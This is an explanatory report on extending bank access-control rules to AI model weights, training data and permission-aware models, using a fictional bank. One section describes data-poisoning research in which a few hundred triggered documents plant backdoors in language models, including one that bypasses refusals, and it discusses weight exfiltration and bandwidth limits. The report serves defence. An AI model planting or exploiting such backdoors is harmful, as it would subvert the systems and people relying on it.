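The training job and the inference service run under service accounts, so clause 7.2.5 of PCI DSS would limit them to the access they need to operate. The inference service needs read access to one approved file and no write access. The training job has to save its results, but if it can't overwrite old versions, an intruder who takes over its account can't quietly alter the live model.

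The registry administrator is harder to restrict because anyone who can grant permissions can give their own account read access. The "none" in the table therefore means little unless a second person approves each change and the administrator cannot edit the logs. Because this account can change what other accounts may do, it is probably a privileged account under Part 500, and Larkfield, as a Class A company, would have to monitor its use.

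To detect tampering, the bank can compute a hash of the approved model file, a short value that changes if any part of the file changes. The inference service then loads a file only if its hash matches. This detects changes made after approval, but the controls on training have to address any corruption before then.

### Five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at frontier AI companies, and used their views to define five security levels, SL1 to SL5. For each level, RAND lists the minimum measures it thinks a system would need to stop a particular class of attacker. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

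| Level | Attackers it should stop in most cases | Main limits on access to the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Only relevant groups of employees have access; a log records which account used the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | Weights stay on servers, never laptops; users confirm their identity with a hardware key; staff prevent or search for stray copies |
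| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Even authorised users cannot read the file directly; few people have access; several people approve each full copy |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; protection of the weights while the model runs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, except for production use; supervision of everyone with physical access |

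RAND's SL1 includes least privilege and multi-factor authentication, so a bank that complies with PCI DSS and Part 500 already uses some of its controls. SL2 adds strong encryption and careful key management, but its threat model excludes insider threats, which RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

SL3 differs most from ordinary access control, because even people authorised to work on the model can't read its weights directly. RAND suggests three ways for them to work without direct read access.

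- Researchers use a small set of functions that the security team has reviewed. One might run an input through the model and return the result. The reviewers have to look for indirect leaks. A function that returns a single weight seems harmless, but a short program can call it once for every weight in the model.
- Researchers run any code they like on a secure server that strictly limits how much data can leave. RAND's example is 400 kilobytes an hour, and it suggests keeping the total below 1% of the size of the weights per year.
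- Researchers work freely on an isolated computer in a guarded room, with no network connection, and nobody may carry storage devices in or out.

RAND would allow at most 100 people to use the output-limited server, 50 to use the isolated computer and 20 to copy the weights. Nobody would have permanent access, and each full copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer.

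The exact caps are judgements, since RAND had no data comparing companies that lost weights with companies that didn't. Its experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. The dispute matters less for a bank such as Larkfield, whose data science team is much smaller than a frontier developer's research staff. Two or three people with permission to copy the fraud model would probably be enough.

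### Approval by a second person

Anthropic introduced stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025. The security measures aim to protect model weights from most attackers, including organised criminals and corporate spies, but not from states that specifically target the company.

Under the controls described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who wants access to model weights must authenticate with a physical security key, give a reason, and have a second person authorise the request when it is made. The permission then expires automatically. An intruder can't open the weights by taking over only one employee's account.

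PCI DSS requires less than two-party approval of every request. Under clause 7.2.3, authorised personnel must approve a user's privileges, but they can approve them once and leave them in place until the next review. Larkfield could probably set up two-party approval with its privileged access management software, which Part 500 already requires. Requests should be rare enough that the approver has time to read them.

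Programs can load the weights without approval. The inference service does so whenever it restarts, so an attacker may find it easier to change the service's code than to request the file. Anthropic therefore also requires extra reviews for some code changes and cryptographic signatures that identify who made them. RAND recommends that at least two people approve any update to sensitive code, and warns that the rule is useless if a "force submit" button lets someone skip it.

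Anthropic comprehensively rewrote the policy behind these measures in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the version in force since 8 July, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company promises to maintain or improve the ASL-3 protections. The policy lists more demanding measures separately as recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. For models that could automate the work of top research teams, for instance, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 and restrictions that would bind even the chief executive. At that threshold, Anthropic itself plans to fund ambitious security research and keep central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems would search for suspicious behaviour.

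### Limiting how fast data can leave

A frontier model's weights are far larger than its answers, so a developer can limit the speed of the connection out of the systems that hold the weights. Answers still get through, but copying the weights out takes a long time. Anthropic introduced preliminary limits of this kind, called egress bandwidth controls, with ASL-3, and expects to tighten them until stealing the weights unnoticed becomes very difficult.

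The time to copy a file is its size in bits divided by the connection speed. A model with a trillion weights at two bytes each is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out at 10 million bits per second would take 1.6 million seconds, or about 18.5 days. Suppose Larkfield's support assistant has ten billion weights, also at two bytes each, for a file of 20 gigabytes.

| Outgoing speed | 2-terabyte model | 20-gigabyte model |
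|---|---|---|
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 16 seconds |
| 10 Mbit/s | 18.5 days | 4.4 hours |
| 1 Mbit/s | 185 days | 1.9 days |

A security team has a good chance of noticing a connection that runs at full speed for 18.5 days, but a theft that takes 4.4 hours could start in the evening and finish before midnight.

A thief can also shrink the file. RAND notes that models still perform decently with each weight rounded to four bits. Rounding would cut both files to a quarter of their size, so at 10 Mbit/s the large one would take 4.6 days to transfer and the small one 67 minutes. With some designs, even part of the weights might be dangerous if stolen. RAND advises setting the limit as if the file were at least ten times smaller than it is.

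Larkfield could set a much lower limit, such as 400 kilobytes an hour, at which even the 20-gigabyte file would take more than five years to transfer. That suits a research server that returns a few measurements, but the support assistant would use up the hour's allowance with 200 answers of two kilobytes each. A limit that leaves room for busy days at the call centre gives much weaker protection. The fraud model is harder still to protect this way, because such models can be far smaller than language models, and a 100-megabyte file takes 80 seconds to transfer at 10 Mbit/s.

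Bandwidth limits therefore protect a bank's small models much less than a frontier developer's largest ones. They also don't stop someone from carrying the file out on a disk, or from using the endpoint's answers to train an imitation. Larkfield would gain more from an alert whenever any account other than the inference service or an approved training job opens the weights. It could also store fake weights where an intruder would look, an idea from the plans Anthropic published in 2024. Nobody has a legitimate reason to open the fake weights, so any attempt is a strong sign of a break-in.

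### A draft standard for the highest level

In 2024 RAND judged that no company could yet achieve SL5. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that includes security engineers from frontier developers, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026), the group's first draft standard, assumes attackers with the equivalent of 1,000 experts and up to $1 billion to spend on one operation. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, the US catalogue of security controls, so its requirements use that catalogue's codes.

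The draft puts the weights in "weight enclaves", isolated networks inside a larger network that has no outside connections. Only systems that need the weights directly, such as those for training and inference, belong in an enclave. Everything else, including experiments that AI models design and run, stays in the larger network.

Under control AC-3(2), two authorised people must approve sensitive operations on the weights or the keys that protect them. At least one must be a "custodian", the most thoroughly vetted kind of employee. The draft suggests enforcing this with cryptography, for example by splitting a key so that neither person can use it alone. This is stronger than a rule in an approval system, which an administrator might be able to switch off.

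Similar restrictions apply to code. Under CM-7(5), an enclave runs only software on an approved list, and researchers can't run commands interactively. Under SI-7(15), the AI chips themselves must check for a valid cryptographic signature before they run anything. An attacker who controls the host computer could still leak the weights by combining several approved operations. Thiergart and colleagues suggest having the chip check the order of operations as well, but they leave open whether this is practical.

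Control SC-7(10) sets bandwidth limits in hardware, so they hold even if an attacker controls all the software. The draft gives no figure for the limit, but it states that the method assumes the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. Where that is false, as it may be for Larkfield's models, the draft calls for other controls.

The draft also divides staff into five sensitivity levels. Everyone fills in a disclosure form modelled on the one the US government uses for security clearances. At the top two levels, investigators also interview the employee and their references. The company rescreens people at the lowest level every 18 months and custodians every 13 months. Only custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Requirement 7 and section 500.7 both base access on what a person's job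 requires, and neither links it to vetting in this way.

Most of this would be excessive for a bank. Signed code and split keys are exceptions, because a bank can use both on ordinary servers and they protect models of any size.

### What strict controls cost

Strict controls slow research down. Many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need full access to the weights, and RAND acknowledges that these tools would not meet any of its three options for SL3. Developers would have to rebuild the tools or move the work to an isolated room. RAND's experts also disagreed about output limits. Some thought companies could introduce the limits without much disruption, while others expected them to seriously harm legitimate work and do little to stop theft.

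The SL5 draft could also make it impractical to train one model across several sites. It requires each enclave to stay within a single building and bars any direct network connection between enclaves. Training across sites requires exchanging large amounts of data frequently, and anything above the bandwidth limit would have to travel on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative workaround in which the sites synchronise once a day by physical delivery. They also ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance connections could be safe enough.

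The draft also says it is unclear whether a private company can vet its staff well enough. A company can check public records and interview references, but it lacks a government's intelligence files and legal powers. The draft calls its five levels the strongest feasible private substitute for government clearances and says companies may need the government's help. Two-person approval partly compensates, since a spy who passes the vetting would still need a second person to cooperate or fail to notice.

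### Insiders and data-centre staff

Requirement 7 and section 500.7 are largely about people who already have some access. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard covers threats from "basic" insiders, such as an employee in another department who has no access to the systems that process the weights, but not from "sophisticated" insiders, whom Anthropic defines as people who have, or can request, "access to systems that process model weights". Anthropic says this exclusion dates from 14 May 2025. The previous version explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

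Under the exclusion, the company does not promise to stop researchers who can request access, but two-party approval still restricts them.

Critics also pointed out that the definition, read literally, makes cloud companies' data-centre managers sophisticated insiders, whom the standard doesn't cover. Anthropic runs its models on those companies' machines, so the managers arguably have access to systems that process the weights.

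An Anthropic employee replied that the term was meant for people with authorised access to the weights themselves. On that reading, the standard covers attackers who are data-centre staff with access only to the machines, and the employee believed the company was highly protected against them. The employee also said this was a personal impression and could not explain why the definition used broader words.

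The narrower reading makes the promise stronger but harder to keep. Critics doubted that current data centres could stop a skilled team with unlimited physical access to a server. Defenders answered that Amazon designed its cloud servers so that its own staff cannot read customers' data, and that an outside review found no gaps in the design. This is a good answer for an administrator who logs in remotely, but it is less convincing for someone who tampers with a running machine, because, as Thiergart and colleagues note, the threat models for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks.

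Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent controls, including role-based access, audit logs and protection against insiders. Larkfield should put similar terms in its cloud contract. It should also ask separately who can log in to the machines, who has physical access to them and who holds the encryption keys, since these may be three different groups of people.

### Protected hardware

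A chip has to decrypt the weights before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing hardware decrypts them only inside a protected area that the rest of the computer can't read. The chip can also prove to a remote user that it is running approved software, so the owner of the weights can withhold the decryption key until receiving that proof.

This is the most direct way to limit what a cloud provider can read, and RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it is important. The hardware is still incomplete. Thiergart and colleagues say that NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, for example, rely on the computer's main processor for part of their protection. They want AI chips that can block access from the host computer by themselves.

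In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas of AI security and a tamper-proof hardware module for storing weights eighth. Neither was in the top six for cost-effectiveness, where the experts favoured cheaper work such as shared guidance and incident response plans. Renting servers with confidential computing may be worthwhile for Larkfield, but designing special hardware would make no sense.

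### Knowledge that leaves with people

Even perfect control of the weights wouldn't protect everything a developer knows about building them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's levels to the techniques and design knowledge behind AI models. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories. Bandwidth limits wouldn't stop an employee from giving away an important technique in a conversation at a conference.

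The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means dividing a project so that few people know all of it. This applies the need-to-know principle to ideas. They expect security to conflict with productivity more sharply for knowledge than for weights, because researchers often make progress by talking to people outside their own project.

Larkfield has a small version of the same problem. A data scientist who helped build the fraud model knows which patterns raise a payment's score and roughly what thresholds the bank uses. When that person resigns, the bank can revoke their access the same day, but they will still remember this information. The bank can limit how many people learn the exact thresholds and change those thresholds after someone leaves.

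## How do the rules apply to training data and training pipelines?

Only two or three people at Larkfield may need to copy a model's weights, but many more people and programs handle its training data. Training makes it harder to decide what access each one needs, because it uses records in bulk and leaves copies at almost every step. The bank also has to control who can add records to that data, because new records can change how the model behaves.

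### From call transcripts to a finished model

Suppose Larkfield trains its support assistant on 400,000 call transcripts. The originals are stored in a call archive, which is in scope for both rules because some transcripts contain full card numbers.

The first step is ingestion, in which a job with its own service account copies transcripts from the archive to a staging area that only the next job can read. That second job runs under a different service account. It deletes card numbers and replaces names and account details with invented ones. It then writes the results to a clean set, puts 5,000 of them in a separate test set and deletes the staged copies.

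Labellers, who are experienced clerks, then open the cleaned transcripts one at a time and mark the answers the assistant should imitate. Data scientists explore a sample in a notebook, a tool for running a few lines of code and seeing the result at once. Both groups use personal accounts. After labelling, a data steward checks the clean set and approves a version for training.

The training job reads that version and saves checkpoints, copies of the partly trained weights that let the job resume after a crash. It then adds the finished model to the registry. An evaluation job runs the model on the test set and records its scores. A release manager who wrote none of the code then reviews the scores and promotes the model to production, marking it as the version the assistant may load.

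In the table below, "add" means creating new entries without changing or deleting old ones, and a dash means no access.

| Account | Call archive | Staging area | Clean set | Test set | Checkpoints | Registry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion job | Read through a fixed export | Add | – | – | – | – |
| Cleaning job | – | Read, delete | Add | Add | – | – |
| Labellers | – | – | Read one at a time; add labels | Read one at a time; add labels | – | – |
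| Data scientists | – | – | Read a sample | – | – | Read scores |
| Data steward | – | – | Read; approve a version | Read | – | – |
| Training job | – | – | Read the approved version | – | Read, add, delete | Add models |
| Evaluation job | – | – | – | Read | – | Read new models; add scores |
| Release manager | – | – | – | – | – | Read scores; promote a model |
| Assistant service | – | – | – | – | – | Read the promoted model |

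Only the ingestion and cleaning jobs handle full card numbers, unless the cleaning job misses some. Clause 6.5.5 of PCI DSS bans live card numbers from pre-production environments unless the firm includes those environments in the card data environment and protects them fully. The PCI Security Standards Council counts development and testing systems as pre-production, and notebooks and most training systems fit that description. Card numbers in old transcripts may still be live, because issuers often give a replacement card the same number with a new expiry date.

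### Bulk reads and clause 7.2.6

Clause 7.2.6 lets only the responsible administrators query stored card data directly. A job that copies 400,000 transcripts looks like what the clause was meant to prevent.

PCI DSS Requirement 7.2.6 sets no limit on how many records a program may read. Service accounts come under 7.2.5, and an ingestion job can't work without bulk reads. The broader objective of 7.2.6 prohibits "direct unfiltered (ad hoc)" queries, but an export that copies the same approved fields every time is neither unfiltered nor ad hoc.

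The bigger risk is that someone changes the export. A data scientist who can edit its code can make it fetch any record the service account can read, which amounts to direct query access. Larkfield should therefore require a second person's approval for each change and limit what the account can read. The Council notes that firms can grant access to particular tables, data elements or views, which are saved selections from a database. If the service account can read only a view with the transcript text and the type of complaint, new code can't fetch anything else.

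Connecting a notebook to the archive under a service account would be worse. The queries would run under a program's account, but a person would be writing each one on the spot. An earlier version of the standard banned this explicitly. Its text, reproduced in Cloudaware's *8.7 All access to any database containing cardholder data is restricted*, allowed only applications, not individual users, to use the accounts of database applications. Clause 7.2.6 no longer contains that sentence, but its objective still rules the practice out. Larkfield can't avoid this by naming its data scientists as administrators, because the exception is for people who need direct access for administrative duties.

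### Exploring before the need is clear

Both rules limit people to the access their jobs require, but a data scientist starting a project may not know which data will be useful. The length of a call might predict whether the customer complains again, or the clerk's wording might matter more. If Larkfield granted access to everything on the grounds that the job is to explore, reviewers would have no way to judge whether that access was excessive, because the same reason would justify almost any access.

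A better approach is to grant access in two stages. Data scientists first explore masked data, in which realistic false values replace the sensitive ones but the distribution of values stays the same. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends masking where possible. Once the data scientists know what they need, they request particular fields for a fixed period. The approval gives the bank the record that clause 7.2.3 requires, and the access expires without a review.

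Masking can hide useful patterns. If twelve customers share an address, a fraud analyst would want to know, but masking that invents a new address for each customer removes the connection. The bank can avoid this by always replacing the same address with the same false one, although this also makes it easier to work out who a customer is.

### Copies that lose their permissions

Storage systems usually attach permissions to a file or folder, and those permissions don't follow the information when someone copies it elsewhere. A training pipeline constantly copies information into new forms. It calculates features, such as how often a customer called last month, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. It also saves checkpoints, which can contain memorised training text just as finished weights can.

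Logs are easy to overlook. Suppose a programmer sets the training job to print one transcript every thousand steps to check that the job is working. If all of Larkfield's engineers can read the log store, they can now read customers' conversations, even though nobody changed the permissions on the clean set.

Requirement 7 and section 500.7 apply wherever the protected data ends up, although neither has a special clause for derived copies. The NSA guidance says that, in general, the output of an AI system should have the same classification as its input. Under a literal reading, a chart of average call times would be as sensitive as the calls. *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) suggests that firms track models trained on payment card data and consider limiting them to people who may already see that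 data. Larkfield could give every output the same label as its input by default and let the data steward lower the label after checking the contents.

A copy can also give access to other systems if it contains passwords or keys. Truffle Security, which makes software for finding leaked credentials, searched every public dataset on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models and data. Ayrey (2026) reports 221,303 working credentials in 6,003 datasets in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of HuggingFace Training Data for Secrets*. One credential gave access to 393 gigabytes of personal data. Larkfield's transcripts could contain temporary passwords that clerks read out, so the cleaning job should search for those as well as card numbers.

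### Shared accounts hide who acted

If three data scientists can all log in as the training job, the access log may not show who used the job's account to read 400,000 transcripts. Clause 8.2.1 requires a unique ID for every user, and assessors check whether the logs link access to individuals. Clause 8.2.2 allows shared credentials only in exceptional circumstances, with management approval and a way to trace every action to one person.

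Larkfield can meet these requirements without giving each data scientist a separate training account. Data scientists log in under their own names and submit code to a scheduler, which starts the job under the service account, so nobody needs that account's password. The scheduler records who submitted the job, which code it ran and which data version it used. Using separate accounts for ingestion, cleaning and training also limits an intruder who steals one credential to that account's step.

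### Write access and poisoned data

In data poisoning, an attacker adds harmful examples to the training data so that the model learns a behaviour the attacker wants. This behaviour is often a backdoor, which appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include the phrase, so the model appears to work normally.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested how many poisoned documents a backdoor requires. They trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, a trigger and several hundred random word fragments,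 to teach the model to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. The researchers ran each configuration three times and trained 72 models in all.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. The largest models trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them took no more documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-weight model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-weight one. Earlier studies had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models much harder to poison.

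The researchers also tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what Larkfield does. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-weight Llama model to refuse harmful requests unless the request contained a trigger. The attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they raised the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same pattern with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

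A bank shouldn't treat 250 poisoned examples as a safe limit. Writing gibberish is a simple behaviour. A behaviour more useful to a criminal, such as telling clerks to skip an identity check when a caller uses a certain phrase, might take more or fewer examples. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether backdoors from early training survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant, though in one of their experiments, further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

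Still, the results are a good reason not to assume that a large dataset will dilute the effect of a few bad records. The NSA guidance, published five months earlier, suggests adding clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned samples. The fine-tuning experiments suggest that this would achieve little if the clean and poisoned examples are mixed together. Larkfield should put more effort into controlling what enters the clean set.

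The labellers have the most direct opportunity. A labeller who handles 100 transcripts a day could mark 250 bad answers as good in three days. Callers can also add text, because the bank records what they say. No access rule can prevent this unless the bank closes the phone line. But a caller controls only one side of the conversation, and the assistant learns mostly from the clerk's replies.

Larkfield also inherits whatever was in the training data of the model it fine-tunes. Some web datasets are lists of links, and an attacker who buys an expired domain on the list can replace the content at those links. According to the NSA guidance, an effective attack on one such dataset could cost as little as $60. The guidance advises firms to ask model providers to certify that their training data contained nothing known to be compromised. This is a reasonable request, but the certification would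 not cover poisoned data that the provider hasn't found.

### Separate duties and data screening

Separation of duties makes it harder for one insider to poison a model. Clause 6.5.4 requires firms to separate pre-production roles from production roles so that only reviewed and approved changes go live. The Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide an activity. At Larkfield, labellers can't approve a version of the clean set, data scientists can't run unreviewed code in the training job, and the release manager can't upload a model. A small team whose members hold several roles can meet the clause through extra procedures, such as separate accounts for development and production work.

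Digital signatures help the bank enforce this separation. The NSA guidance recommends signing the original data, having each person sign the changes they make, and keeping a record that people can add to but not rewrite. It also recommends checking the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the firm should abort the run and audit the database. These measures would expose someone who altered the clean set after the steward approved it. They wouldn't stop a labeller from signing a bad label, but investigators could use the signature to find that person's other labels.

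The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues goes further and would require all outside data to go to a staging area physically separated from internal systems. Under control AC-4(15), automated tools screen the data for poisoning and other attacks on AI models. The screening covers test data, prompts, code and images as well as training text. Data that fails goes into quarantine, where AC-4(9) requires people to review all of it, or a large enough sample to check how well the tools work.

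The draft requires staging even though it calls reliable detection "an open research problem" and considers the best available defences "insufficient against sophisticated adversaries". It also asks developers to invest in better detection. A physically separate system would be excessive for Larkfield, but the staging area in its pipeline gives it time to check a batch before any training job can read it. Those checks should work much better on card numbers, which have a known format, than on poisoned answers, which may look like ordinary sentences.

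### Microsoft's storage link

A 2023 case shows how one permission can expose data to both theft and tampering. AI researchers at Microsoft had published image-recognition models with a link to download them from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Wiz, the security company that found the problem, reports in *38TB of data accidentally exposed by Microsoft AI researchers* that the link contained a shared access signature (SAS) token. Anyone with such a token can use the storage, within whatever limits its creator sets.

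The token shared by Microsoft's researchers gave access to the entire storage account, including 38 terabytes of private data, although they could have limited it to the model files. The exposed files included backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, private keys and over 30,000 internal messages. Microsoft said the leak involved no customer data, according to NetSec.News' *Publicly Shared SAS Token for Storage Account Causes 38 TB Data Leak*.

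The token also gave full control, so an attacker could have replaced the published models. The models' file format can contain code that runs when someone loads the file, so the attacker could have run code on the computers of people who downloaded and loaded models from Microsoft's page.

If Requirement 7 had applied to this storage, the token would have broken the least-privilege rule in clause 7.2.1. But the six-monthly review under 7.2.4 and the annual review under section 500.7 could easily have missed it, because both cover accounts and access privileges that the firm knows about. Azure doesn't keep a list of these tokens, because the user's computer creates them, and the storage account looked private to an administrator.

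Clause 7.2.3, which requires documented approval of privileges, would have been more likely to catch the problem. The token first appeared online in July 2020 and was due to expire on 5 October 2021, but the next day someone extended it to 2051. An approver would have had an obvious reason to ask why a public download link needed full control for thirty years. Wiz recommends keeping public files in a separate storage account and using a different type of token that expires within seven days.

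Storage mistakes still expose AI data. In October 2026, Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* reported that the AI company 302.ai had left 17.6 million files exposed, including more than 144,000 chat logs. There was no confirmed malicious access.

### The Fireworks AI breach

The intruder who breached Fireworks AI, which runs open AI models for other companies, used the company's internal credentials rather than a public link. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reconstructs the events from the companies' notices. Fireworks discovered the intrusion on 6 October 2026. The intruder had reached the settings of evaluation jobs, where customers stored keys and tokens for other systems. Fireworks later found that, for a limited set of customers, the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights. It has not said how the intruder obtained the credentials.

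On 7 October someone used Fireworks' valid credentials to read drivers' licence data in a cloud environment Uber had built for the vendor, and Uber's alerts didn't go off. At least 7,870 people were affected, according to notices in three states cited in Bureau of AI's *Hackers stole data on thousands of Uber drivers*. Cursor, which makes programming software, had given Fireworks a key to a store of traces, the records of what Cursor's coding agents had done. The traces contained unredacted credentials, which led to a tampered extension that Cursor's marketplace served for about 11 hours. Both companies trace their incidents to Fireworks, though David notes that no public statement confirms a single intrusion was behind them all.

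In a bank's card systems, clause 7.2.5 would have been the most useful protection, because under it an evaluation job's keys should be available only to that job. If the bank also restricted which computers could use the account, as the Council suggests, a stolen key would fail on the intruder's own machine but still work on one of the vendor's approved machines. Fireworks reported that the attacker reached some of its development machines on 24 October through a cloud provider that hosted them.

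Clause 8.2.7 requires the firm to enable third parties' remote access accounts only when needed and to monitor them for unexpected activity. The monitoring addresses the failure of alerts at Uber, since a valid login can still be suspicious if it comes from a new place or is used to read far more records than usual.

The credentials in Cursor's traces are harder to protect through access control, because even if Fireworks had a good reason to read every trace, it didn't need the passwords inside them. Before Larkfield gives a vendor access to call transcripts or agent logs, it should remove any credentials they contain and cancel those that still work.

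## Can one trained model respect different users' permissions?

Larkfield can use folder permissions to keep the fraud team's files away from call-centre clerks. But if both groups use a model trained on those files, a clerk could get the information by asking the model. Researchers have proposed two broad kinds of remedy. One uses ordinary software to choose which weights or documents the model may use for each person, and the other trains or adjusts the model to withhold information.

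### The intersection argument

Each document d has a permitted audience A(d), the people who may read it. A model trained on a set of documents may reveal something from any of them. Without further safeguards, its outputs are safe only for people who may read every document in the set:

safe audience = A(d₁) ∩ A(d₂) ∩ … ∩ A(dₙ)

The symbol ∩ stands for intersection, the people who belong to both groups.

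Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues at Microsoft (2025) propose this rule for fine-tuned models in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*. They note that a model can leak its training text without repeating it word for word. For instance, a model trained on confidential pay policies could paraphrase them for someone outside the HR department.

Suppose Larkfield wants one assistant for its call centre (500 people), fraud team (60) and lending department (140). Each department may read its own files, and four internal auditors may read everything. The whole fraud team may also read call transcripts, ten call-centre supervisors may read fraud reports, and six fraud analysts who investigate loan fraud may read loan files.

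| Training data | People who may read all of it |
|---|---|
| Call transcripts | 564 |
| Fraud reports | 74 |
| Loan files | 150 |
| Call transcripts and fraud reports | 74 |
| All three | 10 |

Only the six loan-fraud analysts and the four auditors could safely use a model trained on all three, which leaves out the other 694 people in the departments it was meant for. If the training data also included one memo that only three people in HR may read, nobody could safely use the model.

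Bhatt and colleagues choose training data by searching for a group of people and a group of documents in which every person may read every document. They prefer the combination with the most pairs of person and document. Suppose Larkfield has 400,000 transcripts, 5,000 fraud reports and 20,000 loan files. If 564 people may read all the transcripts, a model trained only on transcripts has about 226 million pairs. If only 10 people may read everything, a model trained on all 425,000 documents has 4.25 million, so this method would choose the transcripts. Finding the best combination is computationally hard in general, so the researchers use a shortcut that tries each existing permission list as the audience. Microsoft offers a version of this method in Copilot Tuning, a product for fine-tuning models on a company's own data. But the number of pairs doesn't measure usefulness, and a model trained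 without fraud reports may be of little use to the fraud team.

The intersection rule is deliberately cautious, since many models reveal little of their training data. A bank can let more people use the model safely by cleaning the documents before training. A transcript without customer details is in effect a new document, which more people may read. Bhatt and colleagues object that cleaning offers no guarantee, and that a company's sensitive information includes internal policies and strategic plans as well as personal details. They also doubt that differentially private training would help. Its standard form protects individual records, but hundreds of documents may describe the same secret project, and protecting them as a group would make the model nearly useless.

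### A separate adapter for each group

The most direct remedy is a separate model for each group of users, but storing and running many large models is expensive. A cheaper alternative is an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes the behaviour of a shared base model while the base model's weights stay fixed. The bank trains one adapter on each group's documents, and its software loads only the adapters that the current user is allowed to use.

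Fleshman, Khan and colleagues (2024) tested this in *AdapterSwap*. They treated 21 websites as separate access groups and trained an adapter on each. When a user asks a question, a separate program ranks the adapters by relevance and excludes those the user may not use. The researchers gave the model the first half of a training document and measured how well it predicted the second half. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model has for each next word or word fragment, so 1 would be perfect prediction. For the Mistral model, perplexity was 1.9 when the user had access to the right website's adapter and 28.2 when the user did not. For Gemma, the figures were 3.1 and 68.0.

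The ranking program put the right adapter first only 69% to 81% of the time. Its mistakes make answers worse but don't cause a leak, because the system never loads a forbidden adapter. Users with several permissions are a bigger problem. When Fleshman and colleagues blended the three most relevant adapters instead of using one, Mistral's perplexity rose to 43.0 and Gemma's to 1,456.

Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) compare three designs in *Permissioned LLMs*. They define a security domain as a set of records that require the same credentials. The first design trains one adapter per domain and activates those the user may use. The second merges adapters for users with access to several domains, and the third trains a new adapter on each combination of domains that users need. The third avoids merging, but the number of possible combinations grows quickly, from 7 with three domains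 to 1,023 with ten. A bank would need adapters only for the combinations its staff have access to.

Under Jayaraman and colleagues' definition, such a system enforces access correctly if every response uses only weights trained on domains the user may access, plus weights that belong to no domain. To audit a real system, they measure "access advantage", which is how much better the model performs on domains the user may access than on other domains. An advantage near zero suggests that the separation has failed or that the adapters learned little.

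For users with several permissions, *AC-LoRA* (Lazier et al., 2025) instead finds the permitted adapters most similar to the question and merges their responses in proportion to that similarity. In tests on two datasets, it matched or exceeded the best existing ways of mixing adapters.

Adapters isolate only what they have learned themselves. Everyone shares the base model, so if Larkfield fine-tuned the base on loan files before adding adapters, clerks could still get at those files. Anyone who gets past the login that selects an adapter can also use that adapter. *Tokenized Key-Gated Adapter Routing* (2026) describes a system that selects adapters with a secret key, and notes that this does not protect against someone who has stolen a key.

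A related method separates restricted material during the original training. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small removable module to a model for each restricted subject, such as virology. The virology module always learns from virology text, and the shared weights sometimes do too. In models of up to five billion weights, removing the module gave results close to those of a model that had never seen the restricted text. For five different sets of permissions, this took a fifth as much training as five separate models. But in the virology experiment, the shared weights learned from half of the restricted batches, so removing the module may leave some restricted information in the model. For customer records, separate adapters on a clean base model are easier to defend.

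### Combining two models

Separate adapters reduce quality because each learns from only part of the bank's data. In *DOMBA*, Segal, Shabtai and Elovici (2025) try to avoid this by dividing the access groups into two halves and training a model on each. When someone asks a question, both models predict the next word, and the system favours words that are likely under both. General knowledge, such as how to write a polite letter, is in both models, while a secret should be in only one and so is less likely to appear in the answer.

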